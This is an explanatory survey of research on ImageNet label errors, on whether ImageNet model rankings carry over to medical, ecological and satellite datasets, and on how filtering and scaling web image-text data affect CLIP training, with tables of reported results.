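*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) presents ReImageNet, the newest full relabelling, which used seven trained annotators instead of a crowd. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes, studied the images before starting, and could see suggestions from several models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Roughly 8% of all images show a different ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none. A third of the images have more than one valid label, a higher share than in any earlier study, partly because the annotators at first marked even tiny objects.

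Volkov and colleagues compared ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Kind | Old labels | New labels | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | fitted to ImageNet | 91.3 | 91.4 | 1 | 1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | fitted to ImageNet | 89.8 | 90.5 | 2 | 2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | fitted to ImageNet | 87.1 | 88.2 | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text | 86.7 | 89.0 | 4 | 3 |
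| DINOv3 | fitted to ImageNet | 86.5 | 87.7 | 5 | 7 |
| SigLIP2 | image-text | 85.8 | 88.4 | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | image-text | 84.9 | 87.9 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | chatbot | 72.5 | 77.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | chatbot | 71.0 | 77.0 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 | chatbot | 69.5 | 74.9 | 10 | 10 |

Under the new labels, models of the same kind keep their order. Four of the 45 pairs swap places, and each time a model trained on image-text pairs overtakes one fitted to ImageNet's labels. The largest lead overturned is 1.6 points, about ten times the standard error of a score on this many images, so sampling error probably isn't the cause. More likely, the models fitted to ImageNet had learned some patterns specific to its labels and lost that advantage under the new ones. The old labels were good enough to compare similar models, but they misranked some differently trained models that scored within a point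 or two of each other.

The new labels may also be biased, because annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, a model of the same general kind as SigLIP, and later from chatbots. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these suggestions may have influenced some decisions. In a case study on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted or included its answer about half the time. The method in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) relies more heavily on models and accepts a label if enough of them vote for it. Models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent in the way that Dorner and Hardt's theorem requires.

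Label errors are more common among images that models get wrong, which matters for benchmarks made up of such images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used ReImageNet's labels to rescore 103 models on the ImageNet images in one of these benchmarks, ImageNet-Hard. About half of the best model's errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Adding the new labels to the accepted answers raised this model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels and leaving out images with no valid class raised it by just 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model also lost credit for naming objects that weren't there. Under this stricter scoring, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

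## Specialised datasets on which the ImageNet order fails

ImageNet, ImageNetV2, LAIONet and ImageNot consist of pictures that people put on the web, and models rank in much the same order on all four. The order is often different on images from clinics, microscopes and wildlife cameras.

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 models trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had collected for a practical purpose. For each model and dataset, they tried 60 combinations of training settings and kept the best result.

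### Six practical tasks

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Correlation with ImageNet | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | name the animal that set off a camera | 15 | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | grade diabetic eye disease from a photograph of the retina | 5 | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | identify proteins in microscope images | 28 | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
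| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | tell malignant skin lesions from harmless ones | 2 | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | diagnose a crop disease from a cheap camera's picture | 5 | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | name the land use in a satellite image | 10 | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The last two columns cover the 14 models with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on the dataset for each extra point on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

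All six scores rose between AlexNet (2012) and VGG (2014), then most levelled off. As ImageNet scores rose another ten points, the gains were about three points on the protein images, one on the camera traps, and half a point or less on the other four.

Seven of the 19 models belong to the same design families as the milestones in the ImageNot experiment, where the order matched ImageNet's exactly. Their scores on the six datasets are below. The scores for camera traps, cassava leaves and satellite images are accuracies. The other three datasets use measures suited to graded or very unequal classes.

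| Model | ImageNet | Camera traps | Retina | Proteins | Melanoma | Cassava | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 63.6 | 88.4 | 38.5 | 92.8 | 82.6 | 97.9 |
| VGG-16 | 73.4 | 75.9 | 92.9 | 67.9 | 95.3 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 70.2 | 95.1 | 87.8 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 74.1 | 92.3 | 67.3 | 95.6 | 87.8 | 99.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 92.6 | 58.5 | 96.0 | 86.6 | 99.3 |
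| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 69.9 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 99.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4 | 73.5 | 92.1 | 69.5 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 98.7 |
| Kendall's correlation with ImageNet | | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

AlexNet comes last on every dataset and ConvNeXt comes first on four of the six, so very large differences in ImageNet accuracy still have some predictive value. The models between those two don't keep their ImageNet order. On the camera-trap images, VGG, DenseNet, ResNet and ViT rank in exactly the reverse of that order.

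### How much of the disorder is noise

Small test sets and small gaps between scores also make rankings unreliable, which may fully explain why the ImageNet order fails on some of these datasets. The retina test set has 732 images, and the 14 better models all score within 1.7 points of each other. On the satellite images, those models score between 98.7% and 99.3%, with a standard error of about 0.14 points each, so neither dataset should be expected to give a stable ranking.

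On the camera-trap dataset, by contrast, VGG-16 leads ViT-B/16 by 3.9 points on 15,215 test images, which is more than seven standard errors of the difference. The true standard error is larger, because a camera takes several frames of the same animal and the images are therefore not independent. On the protein dataset, DenseNet-121 beats ViT-B/16 by nearly 12 points.

The narrow range of ImageNet accuracies also lowers the correlations. Halving the spread of the models reduces a correlation of 0.9 to about 0.72, even though the underlying relationship is the same. It doesn't shrink the slope, so the low slopes are better evidence than the low correlations.

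Both figures are imprecise, however. With only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.4 and 0.6. When Fang and colleagues added a few more models, including two newer ones with high ImageNet accuracy, the correlation on the camera traps rose to 0.43 and the slope to 0.28. The description "little or no progress since VGG" therefore fits the retina, cassava and satellite images better than the camera traps.

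Noise does not easily explain why models that do well on one of the six datasets tend to do well on the others, because it would affect each ranking differently. A model's average score on the other five datasets predicts its rank on the camera traps much better than its ImageNet accuracy does, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87 against 0.58. For cassava, the figures are 0.89 and 0.52. Fang and colleagues found that adding this average to ImageNet accuracy significantly improves the prediction on every dataset except EuroSAT, where the scores are close to the maximum.

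### Possible causes

Better designs could not have raised the scores if the models had already reached the best possible ones. Fang and colleagues checked this by comparing their models with winning entries on Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions and the source of four of the six datasets. On the retina images, the winning entry scored 93.6 on the competition's hidden test images, while the best of the team's improved models scored about 90. Higher scores were therefore possible, but newer ImageNet designs didn't achieve them.

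Fang and colleagues then compared their datasets with the 12 that Kornblith and colleagues had used, on which better ImageNet models did transfer better. The number of classes was not enough to explain the contrast. CIFAR-10 has only ten, and when Fang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on it with their own settings, the scores again rose with ImageNet accuracy. The training sets in the two studies were similar in size. The number of parameters (adjustable weights) in a model didn't predict its scores well either.

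The two groups did differ in the source of their images, which came from the web for all 12 earlier datasets and for none of the six practical ones. Fang and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet using the Fréchet inception distance, which runs two sets of images through a neural network and compares the average and spread of its outputs. The practical datasets scored between 152 and 231. The web datasets scored between 40 and 183, and most were below 145.

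A dataset's distance from ImageNet doesn't predict whether the ImageNet order of models fails on it. The protein images are the furthest from ImageNet, yet better ImageNet models improved results on them the most. The satellite images are the closest of the six datasets, and better models brought no improvement, though this may be because accuracy was already near its ceiling. The cassava leaf images are ordinary colour photographs, and better models barely helped there.

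Image size is another possible cause, which Fang and colleagues did not test separately. They gave nearly all models images 224 or 256 pixels wide. Kornblith and colleagues had given each network images of the size it used on ImageNet, which was 299 pixels for Inception-ResNet v2. That network has 80.4% accuracy on ImageNet but came 13th of the 14 better models on the camera traps, and the smaller images may be part of the reason. The successful check on CIFAR-10 doesn't rule this out, because CIFAR-10's tiny pictures have no fine detail to lose.

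Some indirect evidence suggests that image size matters. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the largest CLIP model, one for 224-pixel and one for 336-pixel images. The 336-pixel version scored higher on all six datasets, by 3.2 points on the camera traps and 4.4 on the proteins. A handicap from smaller images would be consistent across datasets, so the agreement between the six rankings doesn't rule it out.

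### What did help

Data augmentation makes the training images more varied by altering them at random, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. On the retina images, stronger augmentation raised a ResNet-50's score on the hidden test images by about 3 points, nearly twice the range of scores among the 14 better models in the main experiment. After this and other improvements, ResNet-152 scored slightly lower than the smaller ResNet-50.

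The gains on the camera traps were smaller. RandAugment, which picks alterations at random from a list, raised a ResNet-50 from 72.0% to 73.6% when Fang and colleagues used it during fine-tuning. Two vision transformers, a newer kind of network, did not improve significantly. Augmentation that helps on ImageNet also doesn't always help on other datasets. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with another method, AugMix, was 1.4 points better on ImageNet but 0.4 points worse on the camera traps.

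### Pretraining and the strong correlations on web photographs

When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned their 16 pretrained models, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance on the 12 datasets, and the rank correlation was 0.97. When they trained the same designs from scratch, the correlation was only 0.55. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the study as evidence that ImageNet rankings are preserved almost perfectly elsewhere, which holds for the fine-tuned models but not for those trained from scratch.

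Pretraining on ImageNet makes the order of models more like ImageNet's because each model keeps what it learned there. On the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, which has 3,680 training photographs of cats and dogs, ResNet-152 scored 74.0% when trained from scratch and came second to last. With ImageNet pretraining, it scored 94.5% and came first. Most of the breeds are ImageNet classes, so the pretrained comparison largely measures how well each model had already learned them.

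Kornblith and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects both how much a network can learn and how well its built-in assumptions suit images. On a small dataset without pretraining, the assumptions may matter more. In their experiments, the size of the training set affected the correlation significantly only for models trained from scratch. Small datasets may therefore explain the messy order of designs trained from scratch on pets or flowers, but they are less likely to explain the results of Fang and colleagues, who used pretrained models.

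The figure of 0.96 also describes an average over 12 datasets, which hides differences between them. Individual web datasets can follow the ImageNet order much less closely. Calculated from the published scores of the fine-tuned models, the rank correlation with ImageNet is 0.94 for CIFAR-10 but only about 0.59 for FGVC Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 types of aircraft.

A fairer comparison would therefore average Fang and colleagues' results too. Ordering their 14 better models by average rank over the six practical datasets gives a correlation of only about 0.13 with the ImageNet order, compared with 0.97 on web photographs in the earlier study. The two groups of models cover a similar range of ImageNet accuracy. Averaging makes agreement with the ImageNet order almost perfect on web photographs but improves it very little on the practical datasets.

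### 500 designs and the number of classes

Kornblith's and Fang's groups both tested well-known designs, which had survived because they did well on ImageNet. The 500 random designs that Tuggener and colleagues trained from scratch avoid this bias. The designs' errors on eight other datasets had these rank correlations with their errors on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with a version of ImageNet with fewer classes |
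|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | beetles in a museum collection | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 | skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 | coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | tiny photographs of objects | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete | walls with and without cracks | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | tiny photographs of objects | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural | landscapes and other scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
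| Powerline | views with and without power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

On the datasets with a negative correlation, a researcher would do better picking a design at random than picking the ImageNet winner. The failure on Concrete is simpler to explain, since every design had an error below 0.5%.

The subject of the pictures doesn't explain the pattern. The museum beetle dataset gives almost the same order as ImageNet, though its pictures look nothing like typical ImageNet photographs, while ordinary pictures of scenery give something closer to the reverse. The beetle dataset has 291 classes, more than any other in the table, which led Tuggener and colleagues to test the number of classes directly.

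They compared each dataset with the cut-down version of ImageNet closest to it in number of classes. The average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.51, and none remained negative. To control for the smaller number of images, they used a version with all 1,000 classes but only ten images in each. It matched CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline slightly better than full ImageNet did, but much less well than the ten-class version, which had about the same number of images. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer classes.

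The depth of the networks, or their number of layers, helps to explain this. On full ImageNet, deeper designs tended to have slightly lower errors, with a correlation of −0.21 between depth and error. The correlation was 0.25 with ten classes and 0.51 with five, so deeper designs tended to do worse. The best designs on Powerline and Natural were also shallow. A dataset with few classes may not need the extra layers.

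Random variation in training is unlikely to be the cause, because when Tuggener and colleagues trained two of the designs 250 times each on CIFAR-10, the two sets of errors hardly overlapped. The deeper networks were not memorising the training images either, since their errors on those images were also higher. Those high training errors could mean that the basic training recipe suited deep networks badly. Tuggener and colleagues trained the five best and five worst designs on Powerline and Natural for five times as long, and the order barely changed. A shortage of training time is therefore unlikely, but the recipe could still be unsuitable in other ways.

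The designs all need about the same amount of computation, so none has the advantage of size that some of the milestones have. This probably explains why only the milestones largely keep their ImageNet order on CIFAR-10.

Pretraining weakened the effect. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, errors on Natural and Powerline fell drastically, and the correlations with ImageNet rose. This may reconcile their finding with that of Fang and colleagues, who concluded that the number of classes was not the main cause. The number of classes seems to matter a great deal for models trained from scratch and less for those pretrained on ImageNet.

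### Medical and ecological images

*Transfusion* (2019) had already reported similar failures on medical images. Small, simple networks did about as well as standard ImageNet designs on retina photographs and chest X-rays, though they were much less accurate on ImageNet. Both tasks had five classes, so the small number of classes may again be part of the reason.

*CheXtransfer* (2021) compared 16 more recent designs on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Newer designs found by automated search, such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, did worse than the older DenseNet and ResNet. The paper suggests that the search had fitted the designs too closely to ImageNet. That is plausible, but such searches usually also favour designs that need little computation, which may be why these designs did worse on X-rays.

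According to *HistoTransfer* (2021), the X-ray study found no correlation between models' performance on ImageNet and on X-rays, although pretraining on ImageNet clearly helped. *Transfusion*, by contrast, had found no significant benefit from pretraining. Pretraining on ImageNet may improve every X-ray model without ImageNet performance predicting which one is best.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) tested 46 trained models on nine ecological tasks, such as naming plants from dried specimens and recognising what an animal is doing in drone video. Each model's weights stayed frozen while a simple classifier on top learned the task. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in average scores. The rank correlation was 0.55 over all models. Among those above 75% on ImageNet, it was 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.65.

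Stevens concludes that the worse of two models scores higher on ImageNet about 22% of the time overall, and 30% of the time among the better models. The true shares are probably higher, because the calculation applies a formula for Kendall's correlation, half of one minus the correlation, to Spearman's. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the shares are nearer 31% and 36%.

Some of the nine tasks give little information about any model, though. On plankton, the best model of each family scored between 2.1 and 4.2 out of 100, and random guessing scores 2.1. Scores for identifying individual beluga whales were also very low, although specialised methods reach 66.5. Full fine-tuning might change the order on tasks like these, and Stevens acknowledges that frozen weights understate what a model can do.

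The 46 models were also trained on very different data, so the study compares trained models rather than designs. BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of living things, has 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 41.7 on the ecological tasks. AIMv2, a general model, is more accurate on ImageNet (86.7%) but has a lower ecological average (36.9). Among the best models of each family, however, SigLIP 2 scores highest on both, so a biologist who chose the ImageNet leader would have done well in this case.

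### What this means for scale and diversity

These experiments ask different questions, so a failure in one doesn't contradict a success in another:

| Study | Models | Training before the test | Images | Does the ImageNet order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaudeen and Hardt | 9 milestone designs | none | web, 1,000 classes | yes |
| Kornblith and colleagues | 16 well-known designs | ImageNet, or none | web | on average if pretrained, loosely if not |
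| Tuggener and colleagues | 500 random designs of equal cost | none | mixed | only on some datasets |
| Fang and colleagues | 19 well-known designs | ImageNet | medical, satellite, field and microscope | weakly above 70% accuracy |
| Stevens | 46 trained models | various | ecological | loosely |

None of these failures refutes Salaudeen and Hardt's claim about scale and diversity, because the specialised datasets have neither. The largest dataset in Fang and colleagues' study has 46,372 training images and two classes. To refute the claim, someone would have to train the milestone designs from scratch on something like a million medical scans in 1,000 varied classes and get a different order from ImageNet's.

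The failures weaken the evidence for the claim. Model rankings on ImageNet and ImageNot may agree because both datasets consist of web pictures, or because both have 1,000 classes. Tuggener and colleagues' results make the number of classes a particularly plausible explanation, though Salaudeen and Hardt count it as part of scale.

The museum beetle dataset has 63,000 images, about a twentieth of ImageNet's training set, and they all show similar insects from one collection. Yet 500 designs ranked in almost exactly the same order on it as on ImageNet. This suggests that having many classes can be enough to reproduce the order even when the images are much alike, though one dataset can't show that diversity is irrelevant.

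The practical way to choose a model for X-rays or camera traps is to test candidates on several datasets of that kind. Fang and colleagues propose the average over their six datasets as a benchmark. A few datasets may be enough if they differ from one another. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) ranked models using only five of 112 time-series datasets, and the result had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking over all 112. For recommender systems, however, careful selection was barely better than random choice, and they did not test images.

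## Web data for training: when more images beat cleaner images

Wrong labels in a training set change what a model learns, whereas random label errors in a test set lower all scores without changing the models' ranking.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on the kind of error. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of cougars, and 300 of them carry labels drawn at random from the other 999 classes. Each wrong label appears at most a few times, while "cougar" appears 700 times, so a network can still learn the right answer. Now suppose the "cougar" class also contains 700 pictures of Puma running shoes. The network learns that running shoes are cougars, and collecting more images from the same source adds more shoes. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compared several kinds of artificial label noise and found that errors that depend on the image's content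 are the hardest to learn from.

ImageNot can't show how many training images a model needs or how clean their labels must be, because Salaudeen and Hardt didn't vary either, though other researchers have varied both.

### ImageNet with fewer images or fewer classes

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, trained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet and then fine-tuned it on other tasks. These included finding and naming objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, with performance scored from 0 to 100, and classifying pictures from the SUN dataset into 397 kinds of scene.

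| AlexNet first trained on | PASCAL score | SUN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| all of ImageNet | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 500 classes, 1,000 images each | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| 1,000 classes, 125 images each | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| 125 classes, 1,000 images each | 50.6 | 42.2 |
| all images, classes merged into 127 | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| nothing | 41.3 | 35.7 |

Half of ImageNet's images give 92% of the full dataset's benefit on PASCAL and 85% on SUN, while an eighth give about half the benefit or less. For a given number of images, it hardly matters whether they come from many classes or few.

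Merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones, where all the dog breeds might count as one class, removes only about a fifth of the benefit. Tuggener and colleagues found that the number of classes strongly affects how model designs rank, so a dataset with few classes may be good for training but bad as a benchmark.

Huh and colleagues also removed every class that overlaps with PASCAL's 20 objects, which left 771 classes, and the PASCAL score fell by only 0.5. Missing classes therefore seem to matter little, at least when all the weights are fine-tuned. ImageNot's features did worse than ImageNet's on CIFAR-10, and noisy labels or poorer tuning are likelier explanations than the lack of ImageNet's animals, which ImageNot had to leave out.

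More data did not always help. When the researchers separated living things from objects, a network trained on one group recognised that group better than a network trained on both. However, they retrained only the last layer for this comparison. When they trained all layers for a long time, adding the animal images did improve recognition of the object classes. All of these results come from AlexNet, and a larger network may need more images.

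### Captions, size and source

CLIP models trained on web pairs cope better with unfamiliar images than models trained on ImageNet. They lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12. Researchers measure this advantage as effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new dataset − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to ordinary ImageNet models. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to get about 63% on ImageNetV2, so if it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

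CLIP differs from an ImageNet model in several ways that might explain its robustness. It was trained on far more images, from other sources, and it learned from captions instead of class labels. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of captions with their ImageNet-Captions dataset. Each of its 463,622 images has both a class label and its original Flickr text, so they could train one network on the labels and another on the captions, using the same images. Neither network was as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone don't explain CLIP's robustness.

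They also ran the reverse test on YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. A CLIP model trained on it had 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then trained a network on the photographs without their captions, and afterwards trained it to recognise ImageNet's classes on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one class name. This network reached 35.7% accuracy and was about as robust as the CLIP model.

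Dataset size was not the cause either, since earlier studies had found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse. They reached this conclusion by elimination, as with ImageNot. They showed that the source of the images matters, but did not measure diversity or vary it separately.

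Their experiments also measured the effect of cleaner text. Keeping only the images with English captions cut the dataset from 464,000 images to 367,000, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. But keeping every image and replacing its caption with a phrase such as "a photo of a payphone", using ImageNet's own label, raised accuracy by 19 points to 50.5%. In such a small dataset, discarding a fifth of the images hurt accuracy more than the tidier captions helped.

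### Adding a source can dilute robustness

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, tested whether mixing data sources combines their strengths. They used six collections of image-text pairs, from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two general web crawls, one of them LAION.

No source was best at everything. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the most robust models on ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects in odd positions and places. Wikipedia's carefully edited pages did not reliably beat sources with little filtering.

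Nguyen and colleagues then trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION. At any given ImageNet accuracy, the model's robustness was between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from each source alone. The same was true when they used all 30 million pairs, although doubling the data can still raise accuracy.

Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one data source, gives about the same robustness as training a new model on the mixture. A dataset builder can therefore use little compute to check whether a new source would help before starting a full training run.

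### DataComp: the same pool and training code, different filters

Most comparisons between datasets also change the model or the training method. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, fixed both and let researchers compete on the data. Each participant chooses a subset of the same pool of unfiltered image-text pairs from the web and trains a CLIP model on it with the same code. The model is then evaluated on 38 tests without further training.

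The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million pairs to 12.8 billion. At each size, the model sees as many pairs during training as the pool contains. A model trained on the whole pool sees every pair once, and a model trained on a tenth of it sees each pair ten times. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet in per cent:

| Pool | No filter | LAION's filter | Top 30% by CLIP score | Top 30% by CLIP score and similar to ImageNet |
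|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 128 million | 17.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| 1.28 billion | 45.9 | 55.3 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 75.5 | 76.4 | 79.2 |

Every filter in the table beat the unfiltered pool at every size. The best subset of the largest pool had only 1.4 billion pairs. The model trained on it scored 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design, with the same amount of computation.

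The gain comes from which pairs the filter keeps. Gadre and colleagues found that larger random subsets always did better than smaller ones, but when they ranked pairs by CLIP score, keeping about the top 30% worked best.

The filter in the last column depends on ImageNet. It sorts the pool's images into 100,000 groups and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training images, so a human-checked dataset determines which images are kept. As expected, this helps more on ImageNet than on the tests overall. With the largest pool, adding this step to the CLIP filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points and the average over all 38 tests by 1.3 points. With the 128-million pool, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points but did not raise the average.

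### Why the best filter depends on the amount of training

In DataComp, the length of training always matches the size of the pool. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, kept the pool at 128 million pairs and varied the length of training. LAION's filter keeps about a tenth of the pool. When training lasted for 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered data beat the one trained on the unfiltered pool by an average of 7.5 points over 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool did better. By then, the other model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

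A good pair teaches less each time the model sees it again. Goyal and colleagues describe this with a formula in which the error falls as training goes on:

error = a × nᵇ + d

Here n is the number of pairs seen so far, d is the error that no amount of training removes, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the data are. The further b is below zero, the faster the error falls. When the model has already seen a pair k times, b shrinks to

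b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of repetitions that halves the data's usefulness.

They estimated b at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If the half-life were four passes for both, the magnitude of b for the best tenth would fall from 0.18 on the first pass to 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and then 0.09 on the fifth. From the fifth pass on, the model would learn more from a new pair in the fourth-best tenth than from repeating a pair in the best tenth.

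Adding up the passes gives a rough comparison of two plans. One spends all the training on the best tenth, and the other divides it equally between the two groups:

| Total passes | Best tenth only | Divided equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 1.32 |

The strict filter gives better results when training is short, but including worse data helps when training is longer. The sums ignore that any pair, new or old, lowers the error less as training goes on. Early passes therefore count for more, and training must run longer before including worse data helps. The worse groups also had shorter half-lives in the experiment, which has the same effect.

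Goyal and colleagues found the same shift in their fitted curves for ImageNet accuracy. They ranked image-text pairs with a version of the CLIP score that ignores any writing in the image. Keeping the top 10% was best up to about 100 million pairs seen in training, the top 20% from there to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The result supports loosening the filter for longer training, not dropping it altogether.

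This is compatible with DataComp, where the best filter on the largest pool repeated each pair only about nine times. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the same changeover points hold for pools a hundred times larger.

### A hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested what new data add when the amount of training is fixed. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs, removed only harmful images and personal information, and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. Each model was trained on 100 billion pairs, counting repeats, which meant 100 passes through the smallest set, ten through the middle one or one through the full set.

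The largest model's error on ImageNet was 29.6% with 1 billion pairs, 25.6% with 10 billion and 24.9% with 100 billion. Repeating the data a hundred times clearly raised the error, but repeating it ten times was almost as good as using new data. Going from 10 to 100 billion pairs brought no significant gain across a range of standard tests, which mostly cover Western content.

Rarer content did benefit from more data. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from around the world. When the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion pairs, a mid-sized model improved from 35.9% to 41.7% at identifying where these photographs were taken. Retrieval in languages that are uncommon on the web also improved. Telugu, for example, makes up only 0.036% of the data, so only a very large collection contains many different Telugu captions.

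Wang and colleagues also trained models on three sets of 5 billion English pairs. They selected one set with CLIP, one with a filter trained on their own multilingual data, and one at random. The CLIP filter gave the best results on Western-centred tests, but both filtered sets did worse than the random one on cultural diversity. Because all three sets were in English and the same size, the filters themselves must have removed some of the variety. Testing on ImageNet alone would have shown only the benefit of filtering.

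### EntityNet: searching for the right images

A filter can only keep images that the crawl contains. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training*, Ging, Walter and colleagues (2025) instead searched for the images they wanted. They took 135,000 kinds of things from WordNet and Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had language models write more specific queries such as "wolf in the snow". Image search engines, mainly Bing, returned 33 million images for about $10,000 in fees.

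This is close to how Deng and colleagues collected candidates for ImageNet, but Ging and colleagues relied on the search engines' results without having workers check them.

They trained a small CLIP model on this dataset, EntityNet, and compared it with models trained on much more data. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations. The species test covers 10,000 kinds of animals, plants and fungi. In the retrieval test, a model has to match pictures with longer captions.

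| Training data | Model size | Images (millions) | Computing cost | ImageNet (%) | Species (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityNet | small | 33 | 13 | 61.5 | 26.1 | 37.2 |
| OpenAI's pairs | small | 400 | 289 | 63.4 | 7.4 | 49.6 |
| DataComp's best subset | small | 1,400 | 295 | 69.2 | 12.6 | 54.0 |
| DFN-5B | very large | 5,000 | 22,164 | 83.4 | 25.1 | 68.7 |

EntityNet's model nearly matched OpenAI's on ImageNet with about a twentieth of the computation. On species, it beat a far larger model trained on 150 times as many images. It was much worse than the others on retrieval, because its training images came from searches for one object at a time, which find few pictures of complicated scenes.

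A model trained only on EntityNet's 10 million images of living things recognised species with 28.6% accuracy, 2.5 points more than the model trained on all of EntityNet. But the broader model was slightly better at recognising species missing from both training sets (42.7% against 42.0%).

People still influence these datasets, but at an earlier stage. Editors wrote the WordNet and Wikidata entries on which EntityNet's queries are based. According to Ging and colleagues, a filter trained on 357 million image-text pairs verified by people produced DFN-5B. People can improve a dataset too large to check directly by checking the examples used to train its filter.

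### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who design image-text filters now give more weight to variety. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports gains on DataComp's smallest pool from a mixture that favours image-text pairs likely to match but keeps a wide range of others. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering with an existing model helps in a simplified version of CLIP training, and studies how the result depends on the share of good pairs in the pool.

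However, DataComp's pool consists of links, many of which have stopped working, so it is no longer quite the same for everyone. The self-filtering study recovered 11.49 million of the smallest pool's 12.8 million pairs. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), which had an AI agent design filters, recovered only 8.77 million. Scores from different years are therefore not strictly comparable, and a new filter needs to be compared with a baseline trained on the same recovered pairs.

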